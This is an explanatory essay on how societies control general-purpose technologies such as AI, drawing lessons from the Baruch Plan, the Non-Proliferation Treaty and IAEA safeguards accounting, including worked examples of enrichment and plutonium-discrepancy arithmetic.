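# Societal control of AI and other general-purpose technologies, with lessons from nuclear arms control

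## What it means for a society to control a technology

A society controls a technology when it can decide who may build or use it and on what conditions, check that people comply, and change the decision later. Governments have exercised such control over medicines, cars, power stations and weapons, with very uneven success. Nuclear fission and artificial intelligence (AI) are two of the hardest cases. Fission drives both power stations and bombs. General AI models, which write text and software and operate computers, have spread through much of the economy within a few years, while a small number of companies build the most capable systems.

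Early attempts to control weapons were mostly rules about conduct in war. The Catholic Church tried in the twelfth century to ban projectile weapons among Christians, and the Hague Convention of 1899 outlawed poison gas and expanding bullets. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022), it was not until 1945 that governments widely accepted that they might have to stop a technology from spreading in peacetime. There were only a few forerunners, such as the naval treaty that briefly limited the size of warships after the First World War.

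### Deciding, checking, revising

A society can meet some of the three parts of the definition without meeting the others. A parliament may ban a product but employ no inspectors. An agency may measure everything but have no power to act on what it finds, or it may enforce a rule so well that nobody can amend it once it turns out to be a mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in general as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset those goals. Whoever is in control runs a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. For example, ten inspectors with a thousand sites to visit can run the loop but don't have enough capacity.

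Societal control differs from technical control, which is a developer's ability to make an AI system do what the developer intends and to stop it when it does not. Most writing on "loss of control" uses the phrase in the technical sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from people losing control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, which can happen without any machine taking over. If a company alone decides what to build and for whom, the public has no say, even if the company controls its model perfectly. A society can also forbid a machine that no engineer knows how to control. Still, many conditions that a society might set depend on technical control. For example, a rule that models must refuse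 to help with weapons would do little if developers could not make them refuse.

Whether a society controls a technology also depends on who holds the control, since a control can work well and still serve only the people who run it. In nuclear affairs, "society" has mostly meant a handful of governments. In AI, a small number of people now make most of the consequential design choices, according to Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They identify where the wider public could take part, from the choice of data to the objective a model learns to pursue, and they put first the question of whether to build a system at all. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder, which makes it hard to decide how much weight each group should have; they would settle that democratically too. More participation may not be enough. *Gradual Disempowerment*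 (2025) calls for faster and more representative democratic processes, but doubts that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run.

### Governing the uses of a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1992, with three criteria:

- People use it across most of the economy.
- It keeps improving, so that it becomes cheaper and more effective.
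- It makes further inventions possible or worthwhile, as electricity did for the refrigerator and the electric iron.

Steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine and computing are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, though scholars disagree about how long the list should be. AI meets all three criteria. Nuclear fission fits them poorly because most industries never handle it, and this difference matters when comparing the two.

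Societies have usually governed what people do with a general-purpose technology, and have seldom decided whether to permit the technology itself. When organisers lit 100,000 electric lamps at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, an inspector named William Henry Merrill was there to assess the fire risk. Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories, which has since published more than 500 electrical safety standards, according to its standards organisation, ULSE. In 1897, delegates of nine associations, among them architects, engineers, street railway companies and insurers, agreed on the rules in the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, none of which concerned who could have electricity. Installers had to keep outdoor wires at least a foot apart and generators out of rooms with flammable gases. Every motor needed a plate with its maker's name, voltage, current and speed.

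The code contained all three parts of control on a modest scale. The associations set the rules. Local inspection departments checked installations, could demand the results of insulation tests, and could waive certain requirements in writing. A committee of the National Fire Protection Association revised the code every two years, according to a later circular from the US Bureau of Standards. Rules for cars also developed piecemeal. The Netherlands set its first urban speed limit in 1957 and a motorway limit in 1974, then made seatbelts compulsory for front seats in 1975 and for other passengers only in 1992.

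One exception comes from computing, where the US government tried for decades to contain the technology itself by treating strong encryption software as a munition and restricting its export. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon circulated abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but brought no charges, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

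There are good reasons to govern a technology's uses rather than the technology as a whole. Electricity poses different dangers in a bathroom than on a tramway, so the rules need to fit the setting, and a limit on the whole technology would sacrifice many harmless uses to prevent a few bad ones. But governing uses relies on harm that is local, soon visible and bearable the first time. Electrical inspectors learned from fires, but nobody would want to learn about nuclear terrorism by letting it happen. Most uses of AI probably let regulators learn from accidents as those inspectors did, but a few may not.

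### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology becomes entrenched while people are still learning what harm it does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this the central problem of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In the early twentieth century, for example, many people expected the car to make cities cleaner by ridding the streets of horse dung. By the time the harm from exhaust fumes became clear, whole suburbs depended on driving.

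Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, recast Collingridge's problem as a formal argument. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive and slow. Control is impossible at the early stage and not feasible at the late stage, so it fails either way. This claim is stronger than Collingridge's. He held that early control is possible but that people lack the knowledge to justify it, which leaves room for a remedy.

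Collingridge's remedy was to stop trying to predict and to choose technologies that people can correct. Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost, and advised keeping it low by preferring several small units to one huge plant, avoiding large sunk investments and keeping alternatives available. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure all make a mistake harder to undo, and nuclear power was one of Collingridge's own examples. Competition makes the problem worse because, as Genus and Stirling explain the argument, firms or states racing along one path put their effort into going faster and stop examining other paths.

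Some critics object that Collingridge's scheme treats technology and society as separate things, one acting on the other, when in practice they shape each other throughout. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted those affected to have a say but never explained how to identify them, or how they could prevail against more powerful interests. These complaints are fair, but they concern who does the correcting, so the timing problem remains.

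Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed in the meantime. Collingridge worried that late action would be expensive, whereas the main worry about delay here is the harm done during the wait. Both worries apply to some decisions about AI, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download.

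### Four kinds of mechanism

The means of control fall into four kinds, though most working arrangements mix them.

*Technical* mechanisms make an unwanted act physically difficult. During the Cold War, the United States developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps anyone without authority from arming a nuclear weapon. Trager recounts that it shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Suppliers of a scarce input can also make an unwanted act difficult by choosing whom they sell to.

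*Legal* mechanisms control an act through permission and punishment. For example, the state grants a driving licence after a test and can take it away. The equivalent between states is a treaty, with the major difference that no police force enforces it.

*Cultural* mechanisms work through people's sense of what is decent or professional. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists held off on certain recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety guidelines, although no law required them to wait. A taboo is a stronger form of this, in which people hardly consider the forbidden act at all.

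*Political* mechanisms change what the parties stand to gain or lose. A powerful state may promise to defend an ally that forgoes nuclear weapons, or threaten a rival that seeks them. The public can also apply pressure. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died on overhead wires in New York in front of a crowd, and the outcry led to an inquiry and gave the city more authority over the power companies.

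Each kind of control tends to depend on the others. Somebody has to decide who holds the code to the lock, and a licence has little effect where the police don't enforce it.

### From ore to bomb, from chip to deployed system

Technical control works best at a chokepoint, an input that is hard to make, comes from few suppliers and is indispensable to the dangerous use. Whoever controls that input controls the rest of the production chain. Tracing the chain helps identify chokepoints.

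A nuclear weapon begins with uranium ore, which many countries possess. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of the isotope U-235, whose atoms can sustain a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is U-238, which cannot. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers want about 90. The quantities follow from simple bookkeeping, since every atom of U-235 that enters the plant must leave it either in the product or in the waste. If *p*, *f* and *w* are the percentages of U-235 in the product, the feed and the waste, then

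feed needed per kilogram of product = (*p* − *w*) / (*f* − *w*).

Natural uranium is 0.711 percent U-235. If the waste from enrichment is 0.3 percent U-235, a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 89.7 / 0.411, or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, uses 25 kilograms of U-235 as its rough measure of what a first bomb might require. Producing that much at 90 percent enrichment takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, a small amount for a mining company. About two thirds of the separation work goes into enriching natural uranium to 4 percent, so a state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. This makes enrichment thoroughly dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military purposes.

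The other route to fissile material is through a reactor, where some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Operators then separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing, and have to work behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. The IAEA's rough measure of how much plutonium a bomb takes is 8 kilograms. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the fissile materials that matter for weapons. Ore is common and the basic physics of a bomb is public, so fissile material and the plants that make it are the chokepoint.

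The AI chain starts with specialised chips, which a developer installs in data centres and uses to train a model on large amounts of text, images and other data. Bengio and colleagues report that the first stage of training, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, or training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For a standard network, training compute is roughly six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion such values and 10 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

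Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Developers refine the weights in further training and then build a system around them, with an interface, filters and tools. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system that people use. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or publish the file so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

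The later stages of the chain are harder to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute a promising place for control: large training sites are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers from chips, officials can measure computing power, and a few firms dominate key steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. A file of model weights can be copied, unlike a kilogram of plutonium. A rival can sometimes acquire some of a model's abilities without the file, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. They add that methods for spreading training over many sites have made some projects less dependent on large central data centres. Restricting chips can therefore limit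 AI development, but less tightly than restricting fissile material limits bomb-making.

### Stopping the spread and limiting the holders

Control of a dangerous technology can have two aims, and the politics of each are different. Non-proliferation policy tries to keep a weapon or capability from reaching more states or groups, for example by banning the sale of centrifuges abroad. Arms limitation restricts what existing holders may keep, test or deploy, for example by setting a ceiling on two rivals' missiles.

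Powerful states accept non-proliferation more readily than arms limitation because it preserves their lead. Trager observes that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of powerful states, and suggests that a regime that lets a few states keep a technology gives them a reason to police the rest. The excluded states will want something in return, such as security guarantees. Arms limitation requires powerful states to restrict themselves, and each must be confident that the others are not cheating. That confidence requires verification, which means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. States often resist verification because it is intrusive.

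Five questions help to explain how a control worked, whatever its aim: what was it meant to cover, by what means, what held, what leaked, and why? Leakage here means the passage of material, parts, know-how or capability to those the control was meant to exclude. The convention that bans biological weapons is a compact example. It covers the development, production, transfer and stockpiling of such weapons, for all its members alike. It relies on a treaty and a strong stigma, with no system of inspection. Much of the ban has held. Trager found only one state, Syria, that had recently claimed to possess such weapons, and thinks that no scientist could now admit to working on them. The gravest breach was by the Soviet Union, which ran a large secret programme in violation of the treaty. As for why, governments had accepted a ban without inspectors because some of the strongest of them thought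 the weapons less useful than others they already had, so cheating seemed to matter less. Even this short answer involves a guess, because nobody can observe the stockpiles that states would have built without the convention. Trager concedes this but judges that the convention probably did reduce the danger.

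## The Baruch Plan of 1946 for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. The Americans who drafted the proposal thought that even hundreds of inspectors per plant would not be enough. By contrast, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention later settled for a ban without inspectors.

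In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that the atomic bomb was an unprecedented means of destruction, that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. The next month the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, which gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Another, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*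 by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, in which countries run their own nuclear industries, promise not to build bombs and admit inspectors. Barnard and colleagues objected that civilian and military programmes involve the same steps for much of the way. An inspector at a national plant would therefore have to judge what the owner meant to do with the product.

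Inspection also posed large practical difficulties. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Officials in the host country might bribe or threaten them, and each incident could become a diplomatic quarrel. Able engineers would hardly want a job that offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

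The consultants gave most weight to national rivalry. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat first, and suspicion would be constant as long as each country could stockpile uranium and plutonium. They may have been too pessimistic, since good inspection also reduces suspicion, and international inspectors now check state-owned plants under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the consultants wanted a system that the great powers would trust enough to give up the bomb themselves, which is more than that treaty provides.

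### Dangerous and safe activities

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the basis for the Baruch Plan, proposed taking the dangerous part of the atomic energy industry away from national governments. It defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or U-235 of the right quality, and turning the plutonium or U-235 into a weapon.

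| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium; making and separating plutonium | Dangerous | Supplies the fissile material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Contributes nothing to a bomb |
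| Running small research reactors on "denatured" fuel | Safe | Involves too little material, of the wrong quality |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Safe with some supervision | A country would need two or three years to turn the fuel into a few bombs |

The Baruch Plan would have given an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations a monopoly on dangerous atomic activities. Countries and companies could have carried out safe activities under licence, and the authority would have revised which activities counted as dangerous as the science changed.

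International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. With only the international authority allowed to mine uranium, any other mine would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to find out whether a government was using its ore for peaceful purposes. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". They thought the authority could monitor raw materials because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction and because, they believed, rich deposits occur only in special geological conditions. The authority's staff would do much of the inspection during other work, as geologists surveyed the world for ore and engineers advised the operators of licensed reactors. The authority could also design its own plants to make theft easy to notice, and its research would attract capable people who would not join a police force.

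The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. United Nations guards could be little more than a token force. Spreading the plants had a drawback, because it meant building them in countries that did not yet have any.

The weakest part of the scheme was denaturing, which meant adding another isotope to fissile material so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort, and that better bomb designs might one day make removal unnecessary. Within weeks General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the wartime bomb, called its leading scientists together to examine how much safety denaturing offered,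 according to a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the idea was highly speculative and that later experience has not supported it. Diluting U-235 with U-238 makes it useless for a bomb, but an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. Denaturing works even less well for plutonium, since bomb designers can use almost any mixture of its isotopes.

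The mistake mattered because the consultants had expected private and national operators to generate about half of all atomic power, using safe reactors. Without denaturing, most of those reactors would have counted as dangerous, and the authority would have had to run nearly the whole industry.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants and revised their scheme with help from friends who knew little about atomic energy. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Baruch, *The Baruch Plan*), he kept the international authority and its monopoly on dangerous work, but let the authority manage some activities without owning them, which left more room for private mining companies.

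His main addition was that governments would agree in advance on penalties for five offences, including illegally possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

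Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace all thought the quarrel over the veto pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop them. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could not easily back down.

Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. The consultants had not set a date, and Acheson's committee had left the decision to the American government in its covering letter. Both versions began with information and raw materials and came to the bombs later, so Baruch made explicit an order that the earlier report had allowed but not required.

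### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first sign a ban on atomic weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would oversee the exchange of information and compliance with the ban, and the veto would remain. The United States, the only country with bombs, would have had to destroy them without a reliable way to check that other countries were complying.

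The Soviet position softened somewhat in the autumn. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet stance looked like opposition to any verification. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin on 7 November for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in which the cables appear, cautions that neither man necessarily thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The offer was far from what Baruch wanted, because the Soviet Union would have kept both its veto and its own plants.

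At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. By early 1947 it had no real chance of being adopted, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the remaining talks ended in November 1949.

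### Why the plan failed

The order of the plan's steps plainly favored the United States. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium deposits. Baruch wanted to see both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, its bombers and the option of withdrawing. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs in the meantime. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that some writers on AI governance conclude from this episode that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead.

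The order of steps Gromyko proposed was just as lopsided, and the American government had its own reasons for keeping the bomb. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972). As conventional forces weakened, the bomb looked more valuable. Taking all the steps at once would not have solved the problem, because workers can dismantle a few bombs in weeks, but setting up an international authority would have taken years.

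Sovereignty was a separate obstacle. The plan would have put foreign geologists and managers to work all over the Soviet Union. Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind, and their findings could have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe see a general trade-off, since monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority, as they dominated the United Nations.

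Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably the hardest obstacle to remove. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and it continued throughout the talks. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one. Such a late recollection is weak evidence of motive, but it fits what both governments did.

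Secrecy and American domestic politics made the proposal worse, but they were not the decisive reason it failed. In January 1946 American war planners assumed a stock of 196 bombs when there were about seven. Many officials also believed that the monopoly would last for years, so they saw little urgency in negotiating it away. Atomic scientists spent much of 1946 lobbying Congress for civilian control of atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan. A better-informed government might have made a fairer offer, but it would still have needed Stalin's agreement.

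Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have prevented it. They can imagine success only in a very different world, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 or if the two powers had been equals in both conventional and nuclear strength. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The most promising revision would have stopped American bomb production on the first day and dropped the clause on the veto. This would have tested whether the Soviet objections were sincere, and the United States would have given up relatively little, but the plan would probably still have failed over foreign control of Soviet mines and plants.

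A few people wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. But the United States had only 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and its planners had great difficulty finding targets.

### The American monopoly and its end

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946, six weeks after Baruch's speech. The act gave a civilian commission control of the American programme and made fissile material the property of the government, an unprecedented intrusion into private enterprise, as Wu notes. It created a category of "restricted data" covering weapons and fissile material, with penalties for anyone who disclosed it to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Americans could not share even information on industrial uses with foreign governments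 until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A treaty on international control would have overridden the act wherever the two conflicted.

Congress adopted something like the consultants' solution at home, with public ownership of the most dangerous materials, but relied on secrecy abroad. Important secrets had already leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information from it to the Soviet Union. According to a separate Wilson Center publication on Soviet atomic espionage, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, drew up requests for the spies and was one of the few people able to judge what they sent back.

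Some of the help came from a public document, the Smyth Report, which the American government published in August 1945. This official account of how the bomb was made was meant partly to show scientists what they could safely discuss. Wu thought it contained too little to help a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe, who could draw on later research, conclude that it was especially useful to the Soviet programme, whose secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Soviet readers compared two editions and noticed that Groves had removed a reference to an unexpected problem in the American plutonium reactors.

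Espionage and published information could help Soviet scientists avoid mistakes, but the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to produce fissile material. In 1946 its engineers were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that the Soviet programme eventually cost more than the American one.

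The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. *The Manhattan Project* reports that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading science advisers, had predicted in 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. Later official forecasts were less accurate. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet test spurred the United States to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. The number of nuclear weapons grew from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

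## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The consultants behind the Baruch Plan thought it unsafe to rely on inspectors to watch over plants that national governments owned. Twenty-two years later, governments adopted almost exactly that arrangement in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

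Governments could accept inspection in 1968 because the treaty required less of the great powers. The five states that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, and everyone else would promise not to build any. This suited both Washington and Moscow. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, describes in the magazine Asterisk how the two rivals became tacit partners against the spread of the bomb, and how serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

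### The bargain, article by article

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces the treaty's eleven articles in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars the other members from making or acquiring such weapons, or seeking help in making them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by disarming.

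Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars all members from supplying such states with fissile material, or with equipment specially designed to make it, unless safeguards will apply to the material.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. This was a large concession because the article sets no limit on enrichment or reprocessing. A member can build the plants that the consultants of 1946 classed as dangerous, declare them, and come close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Article V also promised cheap access to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, but this provision has little use today.

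Under Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and no limit on warheads, and no inspector checks whether the five nuclear-weapon states are complying.

Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state must explain its reasons to the Security Council, but it alone decides whether they justify leaving. A government could therefore stockpile enriched uranium legally, withdraw, and turn the stockpile into weapons. The same article left open how long the treaty would last, and in May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

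The treaty is very hard to amend. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the treaty's members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's governing board. The members have never passed one, and have instead adapted the system through separate agreements.

### What the inspectors check

The IAEA was about ten years old in 1968 and was checking some nuclear exports. Under the NPT, each member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. These safeguards work much like a financial audit. Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, governments report the accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site.

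Most inspection methods are simple. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists counting, using tape measures and tipping cans to test their weight, alongside radiation detectors and laboratory samples. Because inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, they check many containers quickly, which would reveal a large theft from a few, and measure a random sample precisely, which would reveal small thefts from many. They also compare buildings with the declared floor plans, in case someone has added a room or a pipe.

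The IAEA usually gives governments at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants holding plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere, though it may carry out some inspections unannounced. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Baker puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

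Inspectors judge missing material against a *significant quantity*, the IAEA's rough estimate of the amount needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), or 75 kilograms of U-235 in less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. Baker notes that some critics believe a competent designer would need only half or even an eighth as much.

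How quickly inspectors must notice that nuclear material is missing depends on how long a state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts. The IAEA assumes in its safeguards glossary that the state has already built and tested everything else. The detection goals that follow come from an older edition of the glossary, from 2001.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
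|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

A well-prepared state could turn separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into the metal parts of a weapon within the time the IAEA aims to take to detect that the material is missing. The IAEA may also allow itself more time in countries where it has found no sign of secret activity.

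### The arithmetic of missing plutonium

Accounting is easy at most power reactors. Fuel arrives in numbered assemblies, and inspectors count them. It is much harder at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas, because some of it clings to pipes, some goes out with the waste, and some was never there because an earlier estimate was too high. For each period between two stocktakings, the IAEA calculates

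material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 in spent fuel, ships out 7,950 (including waste) and finds 320 at the end. Then 30 kilograms are unaccounted for, enough for almost four bombs. How worrying this is depends on how accurately the plant can measure its plutonium.

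If the uncertainty is 1 percent of the 8,000 kilograms that pass through, the standard error is 80 kilograms, and a gap of 30 means very little. Inspectors need a threshold above which they raise the alarm. With nothing missing, measurement errors alone will exceed 1.645 standard errors one time in twenty, so an inspector who tolerates a 5 percent rate of false alarms sets the threshold at about 132 kilograms. For a real loss to cross the threshold 95 percent of the time, it must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

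detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

That is 33 significant quantities. If someone took just one, the alarm would go off about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if nobody had taken anything.

These numbers are close to those of a real plant. In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller made the same calculation for a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and got 246 kilograms, according to Lyman (2005) in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* An older study by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had concluded that plants separating 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms of plutonium a year would need additional capability to meet the detection goals. For a time the IAEA also used a second, weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle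 Facilities?*, complain that this lowered the standard until existing safeguards could meet it.

Large discrepancies have occurred, and some took years to explain. At a Japanese fuel fabrication plant in Tokai, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. Most of it was apparently powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument used to measure that powder had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb had been removed. The operator refused to cut open the equipment until a campaign group made the matter public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kilograms.

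A reprocessing plant on the same site had an even larger gap. In 2003 Japan admitted that, since 1977, the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than reactor operators had supposedly sent. It then attributed most of the difference to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely. These gaps are not evidence of theft, but they are too large for the accounts to rule it out.

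Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. Lyman argued for this after the terrorist attacks of 2001, reasoning that travellers had accepted similar inconvenience at airports. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may begin to ignore the alarms or switch the system off.

### What seals, cameras and frequent balances add

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material twice. If the seal on a store is intact and the recordings show that nobody went in, the earlier measurement still holds. Seals and cameras can also reveal a theft too small to show up in the material accounts. Some reprocessing plants seal the tanks that hold dissolved plutonium and keep cameras on the ponds where spent fuel is stored. But Kuperman and colleagues note that many parts of such a plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for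 either method to cover.

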